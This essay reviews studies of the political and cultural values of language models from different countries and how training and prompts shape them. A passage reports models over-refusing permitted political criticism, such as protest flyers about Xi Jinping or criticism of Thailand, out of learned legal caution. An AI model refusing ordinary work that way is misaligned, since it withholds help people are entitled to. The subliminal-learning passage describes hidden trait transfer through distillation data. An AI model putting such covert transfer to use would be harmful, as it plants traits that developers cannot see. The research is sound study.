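Chinese and American models look much more alike when the questions concern general morality. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from each country two surveys that thousands of Chinese and American people had also answered. One covers moral concerns such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The other, part of the World Values Survey, asks whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified.

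All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the survey of moral concerns, the researchers detected no effect of a model's origin. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was from China made little difference.

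The models resembled Americans partly because they were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment, than Chinese respondents were. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what their origin would suggest.

These surveys are imperfect measures of national difference. In the survey of moral concerns, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. The models' answers were closer to the Americans' by a much larger margin. Some models, including GPT-4 and Ernie 4.5, refused to say whether actions such as abortion were justifiable, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison for the survey that asked this.

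Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used a questionnaire with more room for political disagreement. It comes from Smartvote, a Swiss website that helps voters find candidates who share their views, and asks about proposals such as a national minimum wage. Barmettler drew a political map from the answers of 184 of the members elected to the National Council in 2023, then placed 66 models on it.

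All 66 models fell in one small region to the left of the Swiss parliament's average, nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party. Along the main left-right axis, they were closer together than the members of four of the six main parties. Barmettler found no detectable effect of a model's country of origin (p = 0.872) or of whether its weights were open (p = 0.870).

A p-value of 0.872 means that, if origin had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 87% of the time. It does not mean an 87% chance that origin has no effect. If a coin lands heads six times in ten, the p-value is about 0.75, but a coin with a 60% chance of heads would give that result slightly more often than a fair one. To show that two groups are the same, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter and then rule out anything larger. Barmettler did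 not do this for origin, and acknowledges that the tests could miss small effects.

The tight cluster is better evidence than the p-value, because any effect of origin has to fit inside it. Barmettler also compared models in pairs, with the score

$$100\left(1 - \frac{\overline{(a-b)^2}}{100^2}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two respondents' answers to a question, from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes", and the bar means an average over all questions. The leading models from different families agreed 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians of the same party. This score is generous. Two respondents who always differed by the step between "yes" and "rather yes", which is 25 points, would still agree almost 94%.

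The 66 models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. The sample therefore excludes models from Russia, the Gulf states, South Korea, India and Switzerland itself, including many of the national models whose makers promise local values. Barmettler asked the questions only in German. The Swiss questionnaire also reveals little about how models handle the topics that Chinese rules single out, so a model could refuse every question about Tibet and still fall in the middle of the cluster.

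### Different answers on real referendums

Barmettler also gave nine leading models the official texts for 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and asked them to vote. Gemini refused nearly all of the short German texts, which left eight models to compare. These models had agreed most with the left and least with the right on the questionnaire, but on the referendums most were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

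Barmettler considers three explanations. The best fit is that questionnaires cover general principles, while a referendum concerns a specific law with costs. Left-wing parties more often recommended a yes vote, so a model that rejects most changes will look less left-wing without favouring the right. Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones.

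More balanced information about the referendums seems unlikely to explain the shift, because the questionnaire already included arguments for and against, while the short referendum texts did not. The last possible explanation is the change from four answer options to two. Barmettler thinks this lowered agreement with all parties but could not have moved the peak from left to centre, while acknowledging in the paper's limitations section that the scale may still have some effect.

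Models that give similar answers on a questionnaire can behave differently when they have to decide. GPT-5.4 and Grok are both American, but GPT-5.4's votes matched the real result in 98% of the referendums and Grok's in 60%. GPT-5.4 may have matched so often partly because its training text included the results.

### Two studies of national culture

Researchers using the same theory of culture can also reach conflicting conclusions. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede described national cultures with six scores, including individualism and "power distance", the degree to which people accept unequal power. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) found that American and Chinese models followed their home countries on all six. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues,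 2025) found that models from both countries matched American culture better than Chinese culture.

Negru and colleagues asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. The American models generally agreed that governments should ban unpaid internships and the Chinese models tended to disagree, which the researchers read as a sign of greater power distance. But the main comparison included only the statements that the two groups answered differently. This makes the groups look further apart than they are, because it leaves out every statement they answered the same way.

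Averaged over all the relevant statements, the Chinese model DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were closer to those of Meta's Llama in English than to those of Alibaba's Qwen in Chinese on five of the six dimensions. Qwen fitted the expected Chinese pattern well. With only two models from each country, it is hard to separate a country's influence from a company's.

Sukiennik and colleagues told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, which tests how well a model imitates a country rather than which values it expresses by default. For each country, they divided the distance between its real culture scores and the average of all countries by the model's error. A ratio below 1 means that the average would have been a better guess than the model's answers.

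The United States scored 1.99 and China 0.87. Only five of the 20 countries scored above 1. The Chinese models, three of which were versions of Qwen, imitated Americans better than the American models did. This makes it unlikely that unfamiliarity with the United States limits Chinese models, but it is little evidence of which values a Chinese user would encounter in an ordinary conversation.

### The language of the question

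The language a person uses may matter more than the choice of model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from five countries to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote passages for a position, against it and neutral on it. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in these neutral points, the topic for 26% and the model for 12%. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between individual prompts, mostly in their wording. Differences between models, including any due to country of origin, therefore made up about 1.4% of the total. The method compares each neutral passage with the same model's arguments, so it can't show whether one model is further left than another.

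The language of a prompt changes a model's answers but does not reliably bring them closer to the views of the people who speak it. Amayuelas and colleagues found no match with cultural values beyond chance. Barmettler found that the differences between models' German and French votes did not follow the real voting divide between German- and French-speaking Switzerland. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that political positions varied with language across seven open-weight models, though the larger models moved consistently towards the libertarian left.

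A Swedish user of a foreign model might get different answers in Swedish than in English, but the answers in Swedish would not necessarily be closer to Swedish values. Researchers testing a national model should therefore also ask its foreign base model the same questions in the same language.

### Regulated topics and general values

States may visibly change models' answers on the topics they regulate while general social values remain similar across models, which would explain the mixed evidence. If so, a Chinese model should give distinctly Chinese answers only on some topics. DeepSeek, which appears in most of these studies, largely fits this pattern. It refused about a third of Pan and Xu's questions and often answered CEIAS's questions with official phrases. But it answered moral surveys more like an American than a Chinese person, and it was close to the other models on the Swiss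 map. The researchers used different versions of DeepSeek, so this is not a controlled comparison.

The pattern is less clear in international politics. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted since 1946, and asked them to support, oppose or abstain. A model that repeated the Chinese government's views on all political matters should have voted much as China did.

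DeepSeek, the Chinese model, supported only 38% of the resolutions, and on those since 2001 it agreed with China less often than with any other permanent member of the Security Council. A statistical model that gives more weight to the most divisive votes placed it closest to France. The American models did not side with their home country either. GPT-5 supported 97% of all the resolutions, and 96% of those that the United States opposed while China and Russia supported them. The same statistical model placed GPT-5, Claude and Gemini closest to Russia, and all four AI models furthest from the United States.

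This does not mean that GPT-5 shares Russia's foreign policy. Resolutions usually appeal to principles such as peace, development or the right to food, and a model that approves of the principles will support the text even where a government objects to a particular clause. Chupilkin also allowed only one-word answers, so the models could not use the official phrases CEIAS found. Still, the votes suggest that China's influence covers only part of politics. It is strongest on subjects such as Taiwan and Chinese dissidents, and less consistent on human rights and political opposition elsewhere.

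The models from the Gulf are harder to explain this way. Buyl and colleagues found that they differed from the others on equality and minorities, which are general social values. The studies that found convergence included no Gulf models, so the reconciliation rests mainly on comparisons between American and Chinese models. Chinese developers are unusual in being subject to strict rules while also having customers around the world.

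Regulation is also not the only way to change a model's political answers, since Gemini and Grok differ even though the United States has no comparable rules. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) attributes geopolitical bias to post-training and says the language of the prompt amplifies it. If this is right, a government or company could probably make its model give a firm answer about Crimea without changing what it says about divorce.

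### What questionnaires can measure

All this evidence depends on how researchers put the questions and compared the answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested how much these choices matter, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four small open-weight models. In one comparison, Libovický scaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

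$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-h_i)^2,$$

where $m_i$ is the model's average answer to question $i$, $h_i$ is the average human answer, and $n$ is the number of questions. A score of 0 means that all the averages match. By this measure, people in the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and people in Germany and Iran 0.069.

The table shows the distance between one French model, a small version of Mistral, and the American public. The model either gave only a number or explained its reasoning first. Libovický either used a single answer, built by choosing the most likely next word at each step, or averaged many answers drawn at random according to their probabilities.

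| Form of answer | Most likely output | Average of many random answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

The same model was fairly close to Americans under some settings and much further from them than Germans are from Iranians under others. Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, collecting dozens of answers and using several measures. Barmettler used settings that keep answers close to the model's most likely output, as did Sukiennik and colleagues. Haslett and colleagues averaged 20 answers but asked for numbers only. These three studies' comparisons between models are probably more reliable than their comparisons between models and people, because each study tested all its models under the same conditions.

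Averages can also hide how opinions go together. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured whether the models' answers were linked as people's were. With the settings that brought Mistral's averages closest to the American ones, its pattern of links differed from the human pattern by 1.62, while no two of the countries compared differed by more than 0.95.

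A national model could match its country's average on every question and still combine the answers in ways that few of the country's citizens would. A questionnaire can show a model's average answers in a particular language and format. To find out whether the model can represent the different groups of people in a country, researchers also have to check which answers occur together.

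## Evidence on how training passes on or changes values

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether local training brings models closer to the people they are meant to serve. It compared six models made for Indian users with six global models, including the base models for some of the Indian ones. The Indian models were no closer to Indian values than the global models, and no better informed about Indian customs.

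The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, which have between 7 and 24 billion parameters. The global models were GPT-4o and versions of Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Aya (a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere). The table shows how the Indian models did on the four benchmarks when the researchers asked the questions in English.

| Benchmark | Questions | Result for the Indian models |
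| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic values, from the World Values Survey | 10, such as how important God is in one's life | The average American was closer to Indian values than any of them |
| Opinions, from surveys by the Pew Research Center | 94 on which Indians and Americans differ | Three leaned significantly towards American opinion and none towards Indian opinion |
| Knowledge of customs | 46 about India, 20 about the United States | All six knew more about the United States |
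| Etiquette in short scenes | 29 about India, more than 40 about the United States | On average 39% right for India and 49% for the United States, where guessing would give 33% |

### The alignment differential

For the opinion benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so it is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the two sets of answers don't overlap. The alignment differential is

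$$\text{CAD} = \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{India}) - \text{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{US}).$$

A negative result means that the model is closer to Americans. A model has more room to take sides on a question that divides the two countries sharply, so the researchers also calculated a normalised version,

$$\text{nCAD} = \frac{\text{CAD}}{1 - \text{Sim}(\text{India}, \text{US})}.$$

The denominator is the distance between the two publics' answers, the largest differential possible on that question. The normalised score therefore runs from −1, for a model that answers exactly as Americans do, to +1, for one that answers exactly as Indians do.

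One of the questions asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country.

| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very good | 30% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | Under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

For two sets of proportions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, the distance is

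$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}.$$

With these rounded figures, the distance between Sarvam-M and Indians is about 0.77, so their similarity is 0.23. The model's similarity to Americans is 0.59, and the similarity between the two publics is 0.47. The differential is $0.23 - 0.59 = -0.36$, and the normalised score is $-0.36 / 0.53$, or about −0.68.

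Sarvam-M is not a good match for Americans here either, since its answers oppose military rule far more uniformly than theirs do. The measure can also mislead, because a model that chose among the five answers at random would have a similarity of 0.86 to Indians and 0.53 to Americans. Its normalised score would be about +0.62, so it would look strongly Indian without holding any opinion. This may have raised the scores of some apparently neutral models. Gajendra's average similarity was 0.61 to both countries, and it did little better than guessing on etiquette.

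Averaged over all 94 questions, Sarvam-M leaned 22% of the way towards American opinion, more than its base model, Mistral Small. But the similarity scores behind this figure rose for both publics, from 0.33 in the base model to 0.44 for Indians and from 0.43 to 0.55 for Americans. Sarvam's training therefore brought the model closer to Indian opinion, but no more than it did to American opinion.

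Changing the prompt made little difference. Telling the Indian models to answer as an average Indian moved the normalised score by 0.02 on average, and asking in Hindi moved it by 0.06. In Hindi, Aryabhatta and Gajendra leaned significantly towards India, but only by 7% and 4%.

### Knowledge, etiquette and writing

For four of the Indian models, Agarwal and colleagues could compare knowledge of customs before and after local training.

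| Base and Indian model | Accuracy on India | Accuracy on the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to Sarvam-M | 0.81 to 0.79 | 0.92 to 0.87 |
| Gemma to Aryabhatta | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.82 to 0.74 |
| Llama 2 to Airavata | 0.57 to 0.52 | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Llama 2 to Gajendra | 0.57 to 0.45 | 0.69 to 0.59 |

Sarvam-M's fall from 0.81 to 0.79 on Indian culture is about one question in 46. The researchers report it as statistically significant, but that depends on counting 120 repetitions of each question, which are not independent. I would treat it as no change, which is still disappointing for a model meant to serve Indians.

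Sarvam-M lost much more on etiquette. When the prompt named only the country, it judged 35% of Indian scenes correctly, compared with 61% for Mistral. In one scene, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral called this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M called it acceptable. Sarvam-M also did worse when the prompt stated the relevant rule (64% against 78%), so some of the loss was probably in reasoning or following instructions rather than in knowledge of India.

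The researchers then asked 115 Indians to write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for a holiday. One group wrote without help. The others received suggestions as they typed from GPT-4o, from Sarvam-M, or from Sarvam-M after it had been told the writer was Indian.

Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were non-Indian 92% of the time, and included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It did usually suggest Diwali as a festival, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on their own Independence Day.

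Telling Sarvam-M that the writer was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The finished texts hardly changed. Their similarity score against texts Indians wrote without help was 0.575 with Sarvam-M alone and 0.578 when the model was told the writer was Indian, compared with 0.559 with GPT-4o.

All this evidence comes from one country, compared with only one other. Most of the models are small, and several are built on old bases such as Llama 2, from 2023. The evidence doesn't cover the models that Sarvam later trained from scratch. The researchers also compared the Indian models with versions of the bases that their developers had already post-trained. Some of the losses may therefore come from a small team's weaker post-training and have nothing to do with India.

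Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English collections of instructions and answers into Indian languages. A model can learn good Hindi from these translations, but the opinions and examples in them still come from the English originals. The researchers suspect that the deeper problem is a shortage of Indian text in pretraining. They did not test this, although Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained itself, also leaned towards American opinion.

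### State media in pretraining text

Pretraining text can carry a government's views into models that the government has no authority over. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of linked studies of this effect in China's case. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 200,000 from an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use for training.

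About 3.1 million of CulturaX's Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorized distinctive phrases from the state media. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests that these phrases were in their training text.

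To find out how such text affects a model, the researchers did extra pretraining on copies of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on government-scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy the same post-training in English.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers about China that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Training on the other two collections had a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers also asked, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on 64,000 web pages answered that it is, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted news articles answered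 that China is a democracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese but carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, Korean. The researchers link this to the written characters, or parts of characters, that the languages share.

The 80% figure shows how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The experiment also made a large effect likely, because the articles came at the end of pretraining and Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to balance them. Commercial developers mix such articles with far more material. The study is good evidence that state media can change a model, but it doesn't measure how much state media has changed ChatGPT.

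Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5, a commercial model, in Chinese and English. They then asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable to China, without telling them which language each question had been asked in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that had nothing to do with China. Another comparison covered 37 countries whose languages few foreigners speak. In countries with less press freedom, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language. This is a correlation, and the languages also differ in other ways.

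Direct control probably matters more than leaked text. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, the Chinese model's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. This fits Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese models refuse far more political questions than American ones.

Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a great deal, repeat the same phrases, and use a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Many of the languages that governments want national models for fit that description. Adding local text should therefore shift a model's values towards those of whoever publishes most of it, even if the developers only wanted to improve the model's grammar. In a country without a free press, that publisher may be the government.

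Models can also pick up another country's speech restrictions through caution about its laws. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but complied with every request for one about Donald Trump.

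When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. That looks more like caution learned in post-training than absorbed propaganda. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a developer can avoid this behaviour.

### When post-training sets values

The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, seems to set most of a model's positions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

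The researchers compared two popular collections of examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points and left neutrality almost unchanged. These shifts match the collections themselves, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. Developers who use these collections may not realise that they are also choosing a position on immigration.

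The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. With two standard collections of such pairs, Bhatia and colleagues found only small changes in values in most cases, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The two answers in a pair usually took the same position and differed in tone or length, so the model could learn little about values from them.

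The researchers therefore made 9,453 pairs in which the answers took opposite sides. The effect of training on these pairs depended on the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the model already leaned that way. When the model leaned the other way, DPO shifted its position only partway. An older method, PPO, hardly changed the model's position because it penalises departures from the model's earlier answers. A national team that asks local people only which answer sounds better may therefore leave most of the base model's positions in place.

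The mixture of opinions in the examples matters too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups give different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built 11 training sets, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100%. Their agreement score is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2},$$

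where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the trained model gives the first and second group's majority answer. If a model simply reflected its training set, 60% Democratic examples would give a score of 0.6.

All five sequences of post-training methods that Liu and colleagues tried exaggerated the majority view on questions that the training covered. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. Letting a model reason before it answered removed much of the exaggeration. A developer who carefully samples a country divided 60 to 40 could still produce a model that sides with the larger group more than 60% of the time.

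Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the preferences they had created. They started with 11 versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that always gave the Republican answer to one that nearly always gave the Democratic one. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of examples made every version even-handed. DPO on a balanced set changed them little, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become even-handed. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture of examples. A team that inherits a base model with an unwanted leaning should probably begin with supervised fine-tuning.

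### Training on another model's answers

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it is cheaper than paying people to write thousands of examples. Training on WildChat is a kind of distillation, since the student copies GPT-3.5's answers. Bhatia and colleagues think this is why their models became so neutral.

A teacher model's values can also pass to a student model through answers that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models to favour one group or its opposite, then had them answer ordinary questions about common sense, school subjects and arithmetic. They used 5,000 questions of each kind to train small students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. In every combination, students of teachers with opposite leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers, though transfer was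 weakest in the Qwen student. Arithmetic answers can therefore pass on a teacher's leaning, although the comparison doesn't show that any student became strongly partisan.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a more extreme case in 2025, known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes acquired the obsession and named cats as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues found that it largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model.

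Later results conflict on how strict that condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a little transfer from Qwen to Llama. A Llama student that had never named cats in 1,000 answers named them in a few percent of its answers after training on numbers generated by a Qwen model. A Qwen student trained on the same numbers named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

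*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that teacher and student models need not share starting weights, training text, size or design for subliminal learning to occur. The strength of the effect varies by model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding but reports almost no effect in Ministral, a small French model.

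Hidden transfer therefore looks like a larger risk for a Qwen derivative trained on Qwen's answers than for a model with a different base. South Korea's rule that national models must start from new weights may offer some protection, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary language. A preference for cats is much simpler than a view about military rule, and none of these experiments tested a whole national outlook.

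### Training aimed at particular answers

A small amount of training can move a model towards a chosen group of people, according to Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. They asked three models to answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. The question was how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10. They compared the answers with those that people had given to the World Values Survey, using the measure

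$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9} \left|F_{\text{people}}(k) - F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|,$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at or below $k$. A score of 0 means that the two sets of answers match, and 1 means that they are at opposite ends of the scale.

Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model Bielik on 1,180 answers from the five groups of Americans it had been worst at imitating. The answers were to questions about subjects other than God, such as politics and family life, and the training took less than 14 minutes on one chip. Afterward, the misfit on the question about God fell for all five groups, by 16.8% on average. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it fell from 0.365 to 0.289.

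The same approach failed with a small version of Qwen. The researchers trained it on answers from the five Chinese groups it imitated worst, and the misfit rose for four of them. Its smaller size (4 billion parameters to Bielik's 11 billion) may have limited what it could learn, but the two models differed in too many other ways to be sure.

Alongside this improvement, Bielik's misfit with Chinese people rose by 50.2% on average, while its misfit with Slovaks, whom the researchers used as a substitute for Poles, fell by 10.4%. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to training, which they say pushed all of Bielik's answers up the scale. Higher answers suit Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious, but not the Chinese, who mostly aren't. If so, Bielik learned to give higher numbers more than it learned about Americans. A Polish developer may not mind if a model gets worse at imitating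 Chinese people, but a country with both religious and secular citizens could have the same problem at home. The test also used only one question.

Retraining a model to answer questions that its makers suppressed is a narrower task. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. For the training, the company collected some 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics that it had identified as censored in China. It reported that, in its own tests, the new version answered such questions and was about as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original. The tests of its answers concerned evasion and censorship, so they provide little evidence of whether the model's values changed on other subjects.

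The successful experiments used examples that expressed the positions the researchers wanted. Bielik learned from about a thousand survey answers, and Llama 2 from a few thousand articles that praised the Chinese government. The Indian developers mostly taught their models to use Indian languages and follow instructions, often with translated material. They may have had far more examples, but few that expressed what Indians think. The Indian results are therefore strong evidence that language training alone doesn't give a model local values, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer deliberately trained a model on Indian opinion.

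Training also changes a model's answers to a few chosen questions more easily than its general outlook. Liu and colleagues found weaker shifts on questions their training had not covered, and a national team can't list every question on which its citizens differ from Americans.

Positions a model learns later may also be less secure than its first ones. Liu and colleagues took models that had kept their first leaning and models that later training had reversed, and trained both further on opposing answers. In the longer training sequences, this flipped 62% to 83% of the reversed models' answers, compared with 25% to 28% of the others'. A government that trains a foreign base model out of a position should therefore test the model again whenever anyone retrains it, even for an unrelated task.

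## Tests of steering one shared model towards many values

A government that dislikes a foreign model's answers can try steering, which means changing the answers through instructions without retraining the model. If steering worked well, a few widely used models could serve people with very different values, and a country would not need its own model to reflect its values.

### Telling a model which country to answer for

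In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B. They covered 13 countries in seven languages and tried four prompts for each. One prompt was just the translated question. The others added a statement such as "I am from Jordan", an instruction to answer as if from Jordan, or a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer.

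They scored each prompt by how much closer it brought the model to real people:

$$A = d(B,H) - d(R,H).$$

$B$ is the model's answer to the English question with no country mentioned, $R$ is its answer to the prompt under test, and $H$ is the spread of people's survey answers. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. The score is positive if the prompt improved the match and negative if it made the match worse.

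| Model | Translated question only | "I am from..." | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction cut GPT-5.4's average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270, but cut Claude's by only 6%. Translating the question moved three of the four models slightly further from people who speak the language.

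In ordinary use, people are more likely to mention where they are from than to ask a model to predict their compatriots' opinions, and mentioning their country had little effect on GPT-5.4 or Qwen. That may be appropriate, since a Jordanian who asks for advice has not asked for the typical Jordanian view. But the best results came from the prediction task, and a model that can predict what most Jordanians think about religion will not necessarily use that knowledge when it advises one of them.

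The prompts worked best on questions about religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose values differ from those of English-speaking countries in well-known ways. They helped little for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's predictions for those three countries were worse than its unprompted answers overall, getting worse on about 40% of the questions and better on a quarter.

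Trust in institutions and views on democracy were also difficult to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust than Indians reported and missed the unusually high trust reported in China. It also overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science. The models seem to capture the broad contrasts between countries better than the details.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small local models, Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None gained as much from the prediction prompt as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and Jais got worse. This is weaker evidence against local models than it looks, because the score measures improvement over each model's own English answers. A local model whose English answers already resembled those of people in its home country would have less room to improve.

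Prompts can also produce stereotypes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones in the US General Social Survey. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figure rose from about 1.5% to as much as 67%. The models similarly exaggerated the effect of country on answers to the World Values Survey.

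The share of variation that groups explain can rise because a model exaggerates the differences between groups or because it loses the disagreement within them. In both cases, the model fails to represent people such as conservatives with unusual opinions. Suppose differences between groups contribute 10 units of variation and differences within them contribute 90, so groups explain 10% of the total. If a model keeps the 10 but cuts the 90 to 5, groups explain 67%.

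*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when prompts named a country, models' answers remained biased towards Western views and varied much less than people's answers. Describing a simulated person's values worked better than naming a country, especially for countries that models represent poorly. Users could do the same by telling a model what they believe, but they would have to know which of their beliefs matter to the question.

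### Matching the average and losing the disagreement

Suppose half the people in a country rate a proposal 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other half rate it 5. A model that always answers 3 has the same mean as the country, but nobody in the country answered 3. The variance is 4 for the people and 0 for the model. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the people's answers and the model's is 1, the maximum.

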